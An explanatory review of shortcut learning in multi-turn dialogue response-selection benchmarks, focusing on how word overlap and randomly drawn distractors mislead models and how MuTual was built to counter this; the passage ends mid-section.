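# Shortcut Learning and Word Overlap in Multi-Turn Dialogue Reasoning Benchmarks: MuTual, MuTual-plus and the Role of Distractors

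## What is a dialogue response benchmark, and what counts as a shortcut in one?

A dialogue response benchmark is a collection of conversations, each cut off partway and paired with several possible next replies. A computer model reads the conversation and picks the reply that fits best, a task called response selection. The turns shown to the model are the context, the possible replies are the candidates, and a wrong candidate is a distractor.

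Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*, gave the task the form that later datasets followed. They took almost a million two-person chats about technical problems with the Ubuntu operating system, used the actual next message as the correct candidate, and drew the wrong ones at random from other chats, so nobody had to label anything by hand. They had models select a reply rather than write one because they had no good way to score written replies. A conversation can continue sensibly in many ways, and a good reply may share no words with the recorded one.

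Cui, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *MuTual*, kept the format but aimed it at reasoning, with 8,860 items adapted from English listening exams for Chinese students. In one of them a man tells a woman that she has left her phone behind. She thanks him, and he asks whether she enjoyed her dinner. Everything was perfect, she answers: it is hard to take the whole family out, but at "your restaurant" little Johnny had somewhere to play and she had time to talk with her sisters. The man's next line is one of these:

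- A: "Thanks for your compliment for the restaurant"
- B: "I'm sorry that you don't have a good time."
- C: "Goodbye brother! Love you."
- D: "Hurry up honey, or we will be late for the dinner."

A is correct. B fails because the woman has given the man nothing to apologise for. C and D fail because he works at the restaurant and she is a customer, which neither speaker states outright. Each distractor would suit some other conversation, so a model should need the context to rule it out.

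### Scores and chance levels

Models do not just name a winner. Entrants to the public leaderboard, according to the *MuTual* repository, submit all four candidates in ranked order, and three measures summarise the ranking. R@1 is the share of items on which the right candidate comes first. R@2 is the share on which it comes first or second. A subscript-like number shows how many candidates there were, so R4@1 means first out of four and R10@1 first out of ten. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives partial credit all the way down:

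MRR = (1/N) × Σ 1/rankᵢ

where N is the number of items and rankᵢ is the position of the right candidate on item i. First place earns 1, second 1/2, third 1/3 and fourth 1/4.

Random ordering puts the right candidate in each of four positions equally often. That gives an R@1 of 0.25, an R@2 of 0.50, and an MRR of (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 25/48, or about 0.521. Cui and colleagues report a random MRR of 0.604, which cannot be right. The right candidate comes first in a quarter of cases and second in another quarter, so even if it came third in all the rest, the MRR would be only 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.167 = 0.542. The error matters a little because several of the paper's weaker baselines have an MRR between 0.521 and 0.604, so they look worse than guessing when they are slightly better.

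The score expected from random guessing also depends on the number of candidates, and is 0.50 with two and 0.10 with ten. Microsoft Research Asia's *MuTual*, a plain-language account of the dataset, compares a BERT-based model's 85.8% on the Ubuntu corpus with 71% for the related model RoBERTa on MuTual. The Ubuntu score is for choosing among ten candidates (R10@1) and the MuTual score is for choosing among four (R4@1), so the difference in difficulty is larger than the two percentages suggest.

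### Measuring shared words

Lexical overlap is the share of a candidate's words that also occur in the context. Writing R for the set of different words in the candidate and C for the set in the context:

overlap = |R ∩ C| / |R|

Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared words by the number of words in either text, |R ∩ C| / |R ∪ C|, so it shrinks as the context grows longer.

In an invented two-line dialogue, one speaker asks, "Did you take the train to London?" and the other answers, "No, the train was full, so I drove." This context contains 13 different words. A sensible next reply is "How long were you on the road?" Two of its seven words ("you" and "the") occur in the context, so its overlap is 2/7, or 0.29, and its Jaccard similarity is 2/18, or 0.11. A bad reply is "So the train to London was on time." Six of its eight words occur in the context, so its overlap is 0.75 and its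 Jaccard similarity is 6/15, or 0.40. A rule that picks the candidate with the most shared words therefore gets this item wrong. The same rule would get it right if the bad reply were "My sister keeps bees", which has zero overlap with the context.

Counting "the" and "train" as equals is crude, and TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) corrects for it. Lowe and colleagues give the weight of a word w in a text d as

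tfidf(w, d) = f(w, d) × log(N / n_w)

where f(w, d) is how often the word occurs in the text, N is the number of dialogues in the collection and n_w is the number that contain the word. Suppose that out of 1,000 dialogues 900 contain "the" and 10 contain "train". Both words occur twice in the example context. With natural logarithms, "the" gets a weight of 0.21 and "train" one of 9.21. Each text becomes a list of such weights, a vector, and the similarity of context and candidate is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

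cos(c, r) = (c · r) / (‖c‖ ‖r‖)

The cosine is 0 when the texts share no words and 1 when their weights are proportional. The baseline picks the candidate with the highest cosine. On the London example, it picks a wrong reply by a wider margin than plain counting does, because the only words the sensible reply shares with the dialogue have almost no weight.

All these measures ignore word order and meaning, but they can still favor the right reply. In the restaurant item, four of the six different words in candidate A ("thanks", "your", "the", "restaurant") occur in the context, compared with one word in four for C and smaller shares for B and D. A program that picked the candidate with the largest share would choose A, the right reply, without using word order or meaning. A correct answer alone is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. This one item is also weak evidence about the whole dataset,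 in which the distractors share on average slightly more words with the context than the right replies do.

### Kinds of model

Word-count baselines such as TF-IDF learn nothing about conversation. Their use is diagnostic: whatever they score above chance, shared words alone have earned.

Matching networks learn from a dialogue dataset how to score the fit between a context and a candidate. The version in Lowe and colleagues' paper uses two copies of a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word and updates an internal summary. One copy turns the context into a vector c, the other turns the candidate into a vector r, and the model computes the probability that the two texts belong together as σ(cᵀMr + b). Training sets the matrix M and the number b, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. On ten-candidate Ubuntu items, the simplest such network reached an R10@1 of 40.3%,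 no better than TF-IDF's 41.0%. A variant with LSTM (long short-term memory) units, which retain information over longer stretches of text, reached 60.4%. Later networks compare the context and candidate word by word and turn by turn before computing a score.

Fine-tuned encoders have already learned from a large body of text before researchers train them further on the benchmark. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, and RoBERTa uses the same design with more data and different training settings. The encoder reads the context and a candidate response as a single sequence, so every word in one can affect how the encoder represents every word in the other.

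Cui and colleagues ran these encoders in two ways. In individual scoring, the model computes a score g(c, rᵢ) for each candidate separately and picks the highest, so it cannot detect that one candidate is unlike the other three. In multi-choice scoring, it computes h(c, r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄). It still encodes each candidate with the context, but a final layer uses all four results together to choose among them. They also tried GPT-2, an early text generator, by picking the candidate that made the whole conversation most probable.

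Prompted large language models need no training on the benchmark. The user supplies the item as text, with an instruction. As before, the model can either score each candidate separately or see the whole list and name one, a division that *LLMs Struggle with Abstract Meaning Comprehension More Than Expected* (2026) describes for multiple-choice questions in general.

### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the standard account of how a model can score well without the ability its makers wanted. They define shortcuts as "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer" to harder conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom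 right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy drops to chance when the experimenters move the shapes, because it learned position rather than shape.

The example also shows why ordinary testing misses shortcuts. Some decision rules fail on the training data, and others fit it but fail on new examples of the same sort, which is overfitting. The rules that pass both checks may use either the intended feature or a shortcut, and more examples of the same sort can't show which. Only data in which the two features lead to different answers can. Most benchmarks split one collection at random into training and test sets, so a shortcut that works on the training set also works on the test set.

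Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" for a decision rule, but people also use it for the cue that the rule exploits, which predicts the right answer in a dataset without requiring the ability the dataset is meant to test. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as a fact about data that becomes a shortcut only when a model bases its decisions on it. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from how the data was collected. The correlation between shared words and correct replies in dialogue has both origins, because people tend to stay on topic when they reply and randomly drawn distractors make the correlation stronger.

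Word overlap was already a known shortcut in a related task, natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis). McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were answering yes whenever every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. This rule gives the right answer for the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", but the wrong one if the premise is "The actor was paid by the judge". In MNLI, a large training set for the task, they counted 2,158 pairs that supported the rule and 261 that contradicted it.

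They then built a test set, HANS, in which this rule or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer on half the pairs. Four models with high MNLI scores, including BERT, were nearly perfect where the rules gave the right answer, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% where the rules were wrong, with chance at 50%. BERT got 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object. In a replication in *UNMASK* (2026), BERT scored 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads, though the second figure has a spread of almost ten points.

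Models learned this shortcut from surprisingly little data. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, recounted MNLI and found complete overlap in 2,380 of about 392,000 training pairs, well under 1%. About 90% of those 2,380 were labeled "entailment". The models may also have relied on partial overlap, which neither count includes.

Not every model relies on a shortcut in the data, either. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested prompted language models on misleading HANS pairs. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 100% of the word-overlap pairs right, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 40.7%. Adding three worked examples from MNLI to the prompt lowered Llama 2's score to 3.6%. GPT-4 still relied on some shortcuts, however. Its score fell from 85.6% on ordinary MNLI pairs to 54.3% when the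 researchers added an irrelevant truism with a negative word, such as "and green is not red", to the hypothesis.

In response selection, the cues that can stand in for reasoning differ in what a model must read to use them.

Measuring word overlap requires only matching strings in the context and the candidate. TF-IDF relies solely on this cue, so it loses its advantage when distractors repeat the context's words.

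Content similarity is closeness of topic or meaning, and two lines can have it without sharing a word. Gupta, Tsvetkov and Bigham (2021), in *Synthesizing Adversarial Negative Responses for Robust Response Ranking and Evaluation*, list bad replies that stay on topic. A waiter asks what the customer would like for a main course, and the reply is that the speaker knows very well how to make noodles and has taught a friend. The two lines share no words, so their lexical overlap is zero. But a model that represents words by meaning places noodles near main courses, much as the word vectors in that paper place "christmas" near "holidays", and may rate the reply highly. A low TF-IDF score on a benchmark therefore rules out only word matching as a shortcut, and a neural model could still be matching topics.

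Cues within the candidates do not depend on the context, so researchers look for them with a candidate-only test, in which the model is given only the replies. *BenchMarker* (2026) illustrates this with a quiz item whose options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A test-taker who never saw the question might choose the soda can because it is the only drink, or because they worked out that the question was probably about recycling.

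Those two routes should be judged differently, and *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) found that language models use both. Given only the answer options, GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of a sample of school science questions, well above chance. When models tried to reconstruct the missing question, they recovered the original in 83% of the cases they answered correctly on that benchmark and 9% of those they answered incorrectly. Other answers relied on one option looking different from the rest. On a question about heat-releasing reactions, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked "car engine" because the other three options belonged in a kitchen. When the researchers changed the correct answer from "car engine" to "gas stove", the model, still without the question, no longer chose it.

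## Why do models choose a wrong reply that repeats the dialogue's own words?

A response-selection model learns from both right and wrong replies, and in most datasets the wrong ones are chosen at random. Lowe and colleagues trained their networks on equal numbers of true next messages and messages drawn at random from elsewhere in the Ubuntu training data. Researchers later built training sets from Chinese and Korean chats in the same way. Random replies are nearly always about a different topic, so a model can learn to reject them without learning much about how conversations work.

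### What random distractors teach

In one example from the Ubuntu corpus, the true reply is easy to tell from a random one. A user asks about moving some drives, and someone answers "ah not like that". The true next message is "I guess I could just get an enclosure and copy via USB". The random one recommends the commands "ps ax" and "kill", which list and stop running programs. Only the true reply is about drives, so a reader can choose it without following the exchange. Counting shared words would not help here, because each reply has exactly one word in common with the context ("I" in the true reply, "can" in the random one). Across a million pairs, however, true replies are closer to their contexts than random ones in both words and topic.

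A likelihood ratio measures how strongly such closeness points to the true reply. Let s be any similarity score between context and candidate, such as lexical overlap. The ratio is

LR(s) = P(s | true reply) / P(s | random reply)

If the training set holds equal numbers of true and wrong replies, a candidate with similarity score s is the true reply with probability LR(s) / (1 + LR(s)). Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is lowest when the model's output equals the true probability. Where LR(s) rises with s, training therefore pushes the model to rate more similar candidates as more likely to be correct.

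The figures in this table are invented, and "content words" leaves out words like "the" and "you".

| Content words shared with the context | True replies | Random replies | LR | Probability of being the true reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 70% | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| One or two | 50% | 27% | 1.85 | 0.65 |
| Three or more | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.91 |

A program that picks the candidate in the highest band and breaks ties at random would find the true reply 78% of the time against one random distractor. Against nine, it would find the true reply 39% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

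Now suppose the true replies stay the same but someone writes distractors that reuse the dialogue's words, so that 5% share none, 25% share one or two and 70% share three or more. The ratios of true replies to distractors become 4, 2 and 0.43, so sharing three or more words is now a sign that a reply is wrong. A program that still chooses the reply sharing more words finds the true reply only 29% of the time against one such distractor.

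Text matching succeeds when the wrong replies share few words with the dialogue, and distractors that repeat the dialogue's words guard against it. In 2015, Lowe and colleagues suggested replacing random false replies with ones similar to the actual reply, to make the test harder for a model that "naively picks replies with the most words in common". Cui and colleagues had the same aim when they encouraged MuTual's writers to copy phrases from the context into the wrong replies.

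The defense can go too far and create another shortcut. With the invented figures, a program that picks the reply with *fewer* shared words would be right 71% of the time. Overlap does not help identify the right reply only if right and wrong replies have the same distribution of overlap, so that the ratio is 1 everywhere.

It might seem that a good enough model would escape the problem, since it reads the whole text and not just a similarity score. But consider what the best possible classifier would compute when its wrong examples are random. Its odds in favor of a reply r in a context c would be

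P(r | c) / P(r)

or how many times more probable the reply is in this conversation than in conversations generally. This is not the same as how suitable the reply is. Suppose a particular sentence makes up one in 100,000 messages overall, and that people repeat a sentence just spoken one time in 1,000. The classifier should then give a repeat of that sentence odds of 100 to 1 in its favor. Given the way the training set was built, this is the correct answer. A message drawn at random would almost never repeat the dialogue word for word, so one that does is almost certainly the real one.

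A perfect classifier would usually still rank the right reply above one that repeats the dialogue's words, because a good answer to a specific question is even less likely to appear in other dialogues. Real models have to learn this from examples, and exact repeats are rare among both the true and the random replies. The training data therefore do little to correct a model that scores exact repeats highly because they resemble the dialogue.

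### A repeated phrase that beats the right answer

Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Sentence Matching Network for Multi-turn Response Selection in Retrieval-based Chatbots*, give an example from a corpus of real customer-service chats on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. A customer mentions having placed an order, and the shop's representative asks them to check the shipping address. The customer confirms it, then asks whether the shop still gives a free gift to people who save it as a favorite seller. It does, and the customer asks, "What gift do you give?"

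The next table gives the three candidates with two models' scores for each. The overlap figures come from counting words in the English translation.

| Candidate | Overlap with context | IOI | S2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wet tissues." (right) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| "Please make sure your shipping address is correct." | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| "There isn't any free gift. Please make sure your shipping address is correct." | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

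The right answer shares no words with the conversation, while the second candidate exactly copies something the representative said earlier, so choosing by word overlap would select the copy. IOI, a matching network that compares context and candidate word by word, ranks the copy last but still scores it above 0.5. It goes wrong on the third candidate, which combines "gift" with the shipping address and contradicts what the shop has just said. IOI performed well for its time, with an R10@1 of 79.6% on the Ubuntu corpus.

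S2M is Xiong and colleagues' network, which condenses each sentence into a single vector before comparing them. It picks the right answer and nearly rules out the reply that copies the dialogue's words. But it also gives 0.91 to the reply that denies there is a gift, so whatever it learned about repetition did not help it reject a contradiction. The researchers chose this example to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

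### How far word matching gets on real data

The invented figures illustrate why TF-IDF does well on the Ubuntu corpus. In Lowe and colleagues' original test, it found the true reply 65.9% of the time with two candidates and 41.0% with ten. The second version of the corpus has longer contexts and different preprocessing. Its code repository, *ubuntu ranking dataset creator*, lists TF-IDF scores of 74.9% and 48.8% for the same numbers of candidates. With ten candidates, TF-IDF scores about eleven points higher than a trained recurrent network (37.9%) and about six points lower than an LSTM (55.2%).

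Cui and colleagues also report an R@1 of 54.98% for TF-IDF on the Ubuntu corpus, which they contrast with its near-chance score on MuTual. They do not state the number of candidates, which matters because 54.98% would be barely above chance with two candidates but more than five times chance with ten. The score matches none of the four above, and falls between the two-candidate and ten-candidate results for either version of the corpus. A test with four candidates, like MuTual's, would probably give a similar score, but this is a guess. The 41.0% for ten candidates is a better figure to cite because its chance level is known.

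Topic may not explain all of TF-IDF's success. According to the repository, a bug in the first version made the false replies shorter on average than the true ones, and some models could have exploited this. A longer reply has more chances to share a word with the context. TF-IDF's score did not fall when the developers fixed the bug, but they changed the contexts and the preprocessing at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of length.

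Results from two Chinese datasets support the point about distractors. In the Taobao corpus, the makers chose the wrong replies by searching a pool of responses with the last message and five keywords from the context. Xiong and colleagues list an R10@1 of 15.9% for TF-IDF on this corpus, where chance is 10%. For the test set of the Douban corpus, taken from a Chinese social network, a search engine supplied all the candidates, and people judged which were acceptable. Some contexts have several acceptable replies, so the fairest measure is how often the top-ranked candidate is one of them. TF-IDF scores 18.0% on this measure, and random choice would score about 12%.

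Trained models also do much worse on Douban. Its training set has random wrong replies, like Ubuntu's, but its test set does not. Whang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Do Response Selection Models Really Know What's Next?*, fine-tuned BERT on both corpora. BERT ranked the true reply first on 82.0% of Ubuntu items, but its top choice was acceptable on only 44.8% of Douban items. The corpora also differ in language and subject matter, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the distractors. Isolating their effect requires a test that changes only the distractors.

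### Why chatbots keep meeting the hard case

Random distractors matter partly because they differ from the replies a working chatbot has to choose among. Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2017), in *Training End-to-End Dialogue Systems*, note that a response-selection model can hold a conversation by picking the most probable reply from its entire training set. Such a large pool contains many lines that resemble any context, and the model must choose the best of them. Other systems first narrow the pool with a search engine. Retrieval was common in industry around 2020, and Xiong and colleagues name Taobao's shopping assistant AliMe and Microsoft's XiaoIce as examples.

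Han, Lee and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Evaluation Dataset and Strategy for Building Robust Multi-turn Response Selection Model* that the search stage finds candidates by similarity, using either shared words or learned text vectors, so nearly every list it produces includes wrong replies that resemble the context. The selection model then has to choose among candidates that are all fairly similar to the context, although in training similarity was usually enough to identify the right reply.

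They built a test to imitate this. For each of 549 Korean dialogues, they retrieved the ten most similar lines from their corpus and had three people judge every line. On average, about 4.4 of the ten lines were acceptable, so picking one at random would succeed about 44% of the time. A fine-tuned BERT model succeeded 36.2% of the time. The same model scored 86.4% on an ordinary test with one true reply and nine random ones.

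The model scores below random choice, which Han and colleagues do not comment on. A likely explanation is that many of the lines most similar to a context merely echo it, and that the model ranks these highest.

### Copying a line from the dialogue

The studies that directly tested for this weakness date from 2018 to 2021 and mostly used fine-tuned encoders. They show how training on random distractors affected those models, but they don't indicate how well a current language model would do.

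Chunyuan Yuan and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in a 2019 paper on selecting the relevant parts of a dialogue's history. According to Han and colleagues, Yuan's team generated wrong replies automatically by copying words from the context, and models gave the highest score to wrong replies with high overlap. Whang and colleagues took up the idea, training models on the ordinary Ubuntu data and changing only the test set. In each list of ten candidates, they replaced one random distractor with a random line from the context. They also left the line in its place in the dialogue, since a model might need it to find the right answer.

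They tested BERT and ELECTRA, an encoder trained to detect which words in a text another model has replaced. A plus sign marks versions trained further on Ubuntu text before fine-tuning.

| Model | R10@1, ordinary test | R10@1, with copied line | MRR, ordinary test | MRR, with copied line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.820 | 0.199 | 0.887 | 0.561 |
| BERT+ | 0.862 | 0.203 | 0.915 | 0.573 |
| ELECTRA | 0.826 | 0.304 | 0.890 | 0.614 |
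| ELECTRA+ | 0.861 | 0.329 | 0.914 | 0.636 |

Eight of the nine distractors are the same in both tests, so the copied line alone accounts for the drop. BERT drops 62 points, so it scored the copied line above the true reply on at least 62% of items.

When BERT did not rank the true reply first, it usually ranked it second. If it had always done so, its MRR would have been 0.199 + 0.801/2 = 0.600. Its actual MRR was 0.561, which is possible only if the true reply came second on at least 57% of all items. So BERT still ranked the true reply above the random distractors most of the time, as it had learned to do.

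Whang and colleagues also found that the ordinary models tended to get worse on the copied-line test as training went on. This is probably the most direct evidence that the training itself causes the problem. A model that merely lacked some skill would be expected to stay bad or improve slowly, while one that is learning to equate similarity with correctness should get worse.

The difference between BERT and ELECTRA is consistent with this. BERT's original training also included next-sentence prediction, the task of deciding whether one passage followed another. In half the cases the second passage came from a different document, so BERT was trained on random distractors before it saw any dialogue. Whang and colleagues suggest that this made it prone to choosing related sentences over actual next ones. ELECTRA, which was not trained on this task, did about ten points better with the copied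 line, although the two models were almost level on the ordinary test. The explanation is plausible but untested, because the models differ in other ways too. RoBERTa would have been a better comparison because it keeps BERT's design but drops next-sentence prediction, but Whang and colleagues did not include it.

A developer relying on the ordinary test would also have chosen the wrong model. BERT+ beats plain ELECTRA by 3.6 points on that test but loses to it by 10.1 points when one candidate is a copied line. Extra training on Ubuntu text raised BERT's ordinary score by 4.2 points and its copied-line score by 0.4. Nearly all of the 4.2-point gain came from better distinguishing the true reply from unrelated ones.

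Whang and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance by adding training tasks. *Pneg* (2022) applied the same test to PersonaChat, a dataset of small talk between people with assigned personalities, because nobody had written adversarial distractors for that dataset.

A copied line is an artificial mistake. People seldom repeat a whole sentence from the conversation, and a chatbot developer could block exact repeats with a simple filter. A few copied lines may even be acceptable, since Ubuntu chats contain messages like "ok" and "lol" that a user could well repeat. The low scores are therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would fail in use. But they do show that the models rely on resemblance to the context, because a copied line resembles the context as closely as any reply can and is usually wrong because somebody has already said it.

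### Seven kinds of plausible mistake

A filter for exact repeats would not catch a reply that gets the tense wrong. To test for such errors, Han and colleagues went through the logs of a working Korean chatbot service and sorted its frequent mistakes into seven types. Five annotators then wrote 200 short dialogues, each with two correct replies and a varying number of wrong ones based on these types. Each of the 2,220 test cases pairs one correct reply with one wrong reply, and the model passes if it scores the correct one higher.

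The model was BERT, fine-tuned on 500,000 context-reply pairs, half of them with random replies. The scores are averages over ten training runs, and random guessing would score 50% in every case.

| Error type | Example of a wrong reply | Cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A hungry speaker, asked what they want to eat, says again that they are hungry | 400 | 12.9% |
| Negation | "Yes, indeed", it's not that cold, in reply to a remark that it is freezing | 454 | 36.1% |
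| Lexical contradiction | Agreeing that it is freezing because it is far too hot | 254 | 41.1% |
| Tense | "You really enjoyed it", to someone who has yet to see the film | 158 | 41.8% |
| Interrogative word | Asking who is pretty when the speakers have just named her | 236 | 46.1% |
| Topic | Advice to bring an umbrella on a day that is sunny and warm | 344 | 50.7% |
| Subject-object | Thanking someone for a compliment that they paid to a pop group | 374 | 55.0% |
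| All | | 2,220 | 39.4% |

The true reply ranks above a single human-written wrong reply 39.4% of the time overall, while it ranks first 86.4% of the time on the ordinary test. The real difference is larger than it looks because the ordinary test has ten candidates. To rank first, the true reply must rank above all nine distractors, so it ranks above any particular one at least 86.4% of the time, and probably far more often.

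On repetition, BERT chose the wrong reply 87.1% of the time. In a two-way choice, a model that knew nothing relevant would be right about half the time, and so would one whose cue was equally strong in both replies. To be wrong consistently, a model needs a cue that distinguishes the replies but favors the wrong one.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the 39.4%. The 2,220 cases are not independent, because each wrong reply appears with both correct replies to its dialogue. But even if there were only 200 independent cases, one per dialogue, 39.4% would be three standard errors below 50%.

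Repetition accounts for much of the deficit. Without its 400 cases, the average over the other six types is about 45%. On most of these types, the model was unable to tell the replies apart rather than misled. For example, umbrellas and sunshine are both about weather, so a model that goes by topic can hardly separate the two replies, and the score on this type was 50.7%.

Negation is the exception, at 36.1%. The annotators made these replies by adding or removing a negative, which barely changes a sentence's words but reverses its meaning. If the two replies in each case were otherwise alike, a model that ignored negation should score about 50%. The lower figure suggests that many of the wrong replies were also closer to the context than the correct ones. The example in the table fits this explanation because it reuses the word "cold" from the remark it appears to agree with.

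Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, found a similar insensitivity to negation in a model that writes replies instead of selecting them. They negated the main verb in Ubuntu contexts, so that a request to do something became a request not to, and measured how well the technical verbs and nouns in the model's replies matched those in the recorded replies. If the negation affected the model's replies as it should, they would match the recorded ones less well. The verb score went from 5.94 to 6.06 and the noun score from 3.52 to 3.42, neither a significant change. This is weak support, because such low scores mean that the replies hardly matched the recorded ones even before the negation.

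Han and colleagues chose their error types from mistakes that a deployed system had already made, so their test was bound to be hard for similar models. Its 39.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary conversation. The comparison between error types is more useful. BERT did worst when the wrong reply simply copied the dialogue and best when it only shared a topic or mixed up who did what. They also tried a training method that discounts word overlap, and it helped most with repetition.

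### Wrong answers built from the dialogue's numbers

Wrong options that repeat a single phrase from the dialogue also mislead models. *TIMEDIAL* (Qin, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) removes one time expression from each of 1,104 everyday English dialogues and asks models to fill the gap from four options, two of which are correct. Annotators writing the wrong options first had to try reusing another time expression from the same dialogue. If none fit the gap, they had to try reusing a number, and they could invent an option only if that failed too. In the final dataset, 16.3% of the wrong options repeat a whole phrase and 49.6% repeat a number.

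In one dialogue, a man wants to rent a summer house for six weeks, but the agent will only let it for two months. The man answers that his holiday is only ____, but his brother's family could take the house for the other two weeks. The correct options are "six weeks" and "45 days", and the wrong ones are "two months" and "six decades". A program that looked for exact matches would choose "six weeks" and "two months", which both occur in the dialogue, and get one right and one wrong.

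Qin and colleagues give a model credit only when its two highest-ranked options are both correct. There are six ways to choose two options from four, so random guessing succeeds 16.7% of the time. A large BERT model fine-tuned as a classifier on similar dialogues reached 53.2%. A smaller BERT reached 67.4% when the researchers had it estimate how probable each option was as the missing text, which is closer to BERT's original training task.

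According to TensorFlow's catalog page for the dataset, *time_dial*, people get 97.8% and the best version of T5, a text-generating model from Google, gets 73%. The paper's abstract gives the gap as 23 points, which would put the model nearer 75%.

Qin and colleagues conclude from their error analysis that the models relied on shallow cues from the time expressions already in the dialogue. The total scores alone would not establish this, because most of the items call for everyday knowledge, such as how long a walk to the office takes, and a model that lacks this knowledge can fail them whether or not any option repeats the dialogue.

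## How was MuTual built to defeat word matching, and did it succeed?

MuTual was designed so that counting the words a reply shares with the dialogue would not help identify the right reply, and it largely succeeded. TF-IDF picks the right reply on 27.9% of test items, compared with 25% for random guessing. The MuTual paper also concludes that models must reason to do well on the dataset, but this does not follow, because a model could instead rely on topic or on cues within the candidate replies.

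### From a listening exam to four replies

The dialogues come from English listening exams for Chinese high-school students, which Cui and colleagues collected from public websites. A student hears a recording, reads a question about it and picks one of three options. Cui and colleagues kept only recordings of two people talking. They used commercial software to convert the audio and the images of the answer keys to text, and people corrected the results.

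Annotators then turned each exam question into a choice of next line:

1. They cut the dialogue after the clue that answers the question.
2. They wrote the right reply from the correct exam option.
3. They wrote two distractors from the two wrong options.
4. They wrote one more distractor from the correct option, with a different mistake in it.

In the restaurant item, the extra distractor is the apology. A model can rule out the other two distractors by inferring the speakers' relationship, but that isn't enough to rule out the apology.

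One conversation can yield several items. In one exam dialogue, Della, a singer in Manchester for a concert, recalls that her legs shook when she first sang in public. One item stops there and tests whether the model can tell that she was nervous. Another continues until she has described her plans for the evening, and the correct reply is about looking forward to her performance. Cui and colleagues kept all items from the same conversation in the same part of the data, so that a model could not be trained on a test dialogue.

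Annotators had to write distractors that made sense by themselves, so that only the context could rule them out, and were encouraged to copy phrases from the dialogue. In one item, for example, a student who had trouble paying school fees says that a scholarship has come through. The right reply is "I am glad to hear that you will continue your studies", and about a third of its words occur in the dialogue. One distractor is "Why you have not received the scholarship?" Six of its seven words occur in the dialogue, so a program that counts shared words would score it above the right reply, although it contradicts what the student has just said.

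The five annotators were graduate students of English who had passed China's highest test for English majors. Each drafted practice batches of 170 items until the work was accurate enough. They could skip any conversation that did not suit the format. Two inspectors checked the results, and the team discarded an item if either inspector doubted that the reply marked correct was right or that it was the only right one.

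MuTual contains 8,860 items drawn from 6,371 dialogues and 11,323 exam questions. The dialogues average 4.73 turns of about 20 words each. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *FCM*, report 7,088 items for training, 886 for development and 886 for testing. Microsoft Research Asia lists 6,088 training items, which must be a mistake because the three parts would then total 7,860.

### Six types of reasoning

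Cui and colleagues sorted a sample of test items by the reasoning that each seemed to need.

| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intention prediction | 31% | A student who has won a scholarship will stay in school |
| Multi-fact reasoning | 24% | A museum paid $2,000 for a painting that is now worth $2,000,000, and the reply must match these facts |
| Situational reasoning | 16% | A man told not to smoke is in a restaurant, and not in a hospital or on a bus |
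| Attitude reasoning | 13% | A singer whose legs shook was nervous, not happy |
| Other common sense | 9% | A restaurant with no free tables is popular |
| Algebraic reasoning | 7% | Two tickets cost $9, so each costs $4.50 |

These labels describe how a person might solve an item, and a model may solve it differently. The total score is also a limited measure of performance on any one type, because each type is only a share of the test set. If 7% of the test set is algebraic, or about 62 items, a model could fail all of them and still score 93%.

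### Counting words in one item

Cui and colleagues show an algebraic item that their multi-choice RoBERTa got wrong. A woman asks, "Do you know what time it is right now in New York?" The man says, "Let me see," and continues, "It's 5:00 pm now, in New York is 6 hours behind." The next table counts how many of each candidate's distinct words appear in these two turns. The last column leaves out small words ("let", "me", "see", "it", "is", "now", "in" and "as well").

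| Candidate | Words shared | Overlap | Overlap without small words |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Let me see, 7 hours behind", followed by the whole of the right reply | 11 of 14 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| "5 hours ahead. It is 11:00 pm now in New York." | 8 of 11 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| "Is it 5:00 pm as well?" | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| "It is 11:00 am now in New York." (right) | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A word-matching program that uses all the words picks the first candidate. If it skips the small words, it picks the third, as RoBERTa did, and the right reply drops to last place. Counting shared words instead of measuring their proportion does not help either, because the first distractor contains the whole right reply and so must share at least as many words with the dialogue.

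To solve the item, a reader has to subtract six hours from 5:00 pm. The result, 11:00 am, rules out the second and third candidates. The first gives the correct time but says New York is seven hours behind, which contradicts the man. A method that counts shared words treats that "7" as just another unmatched word.

### Overlap on average and within an item

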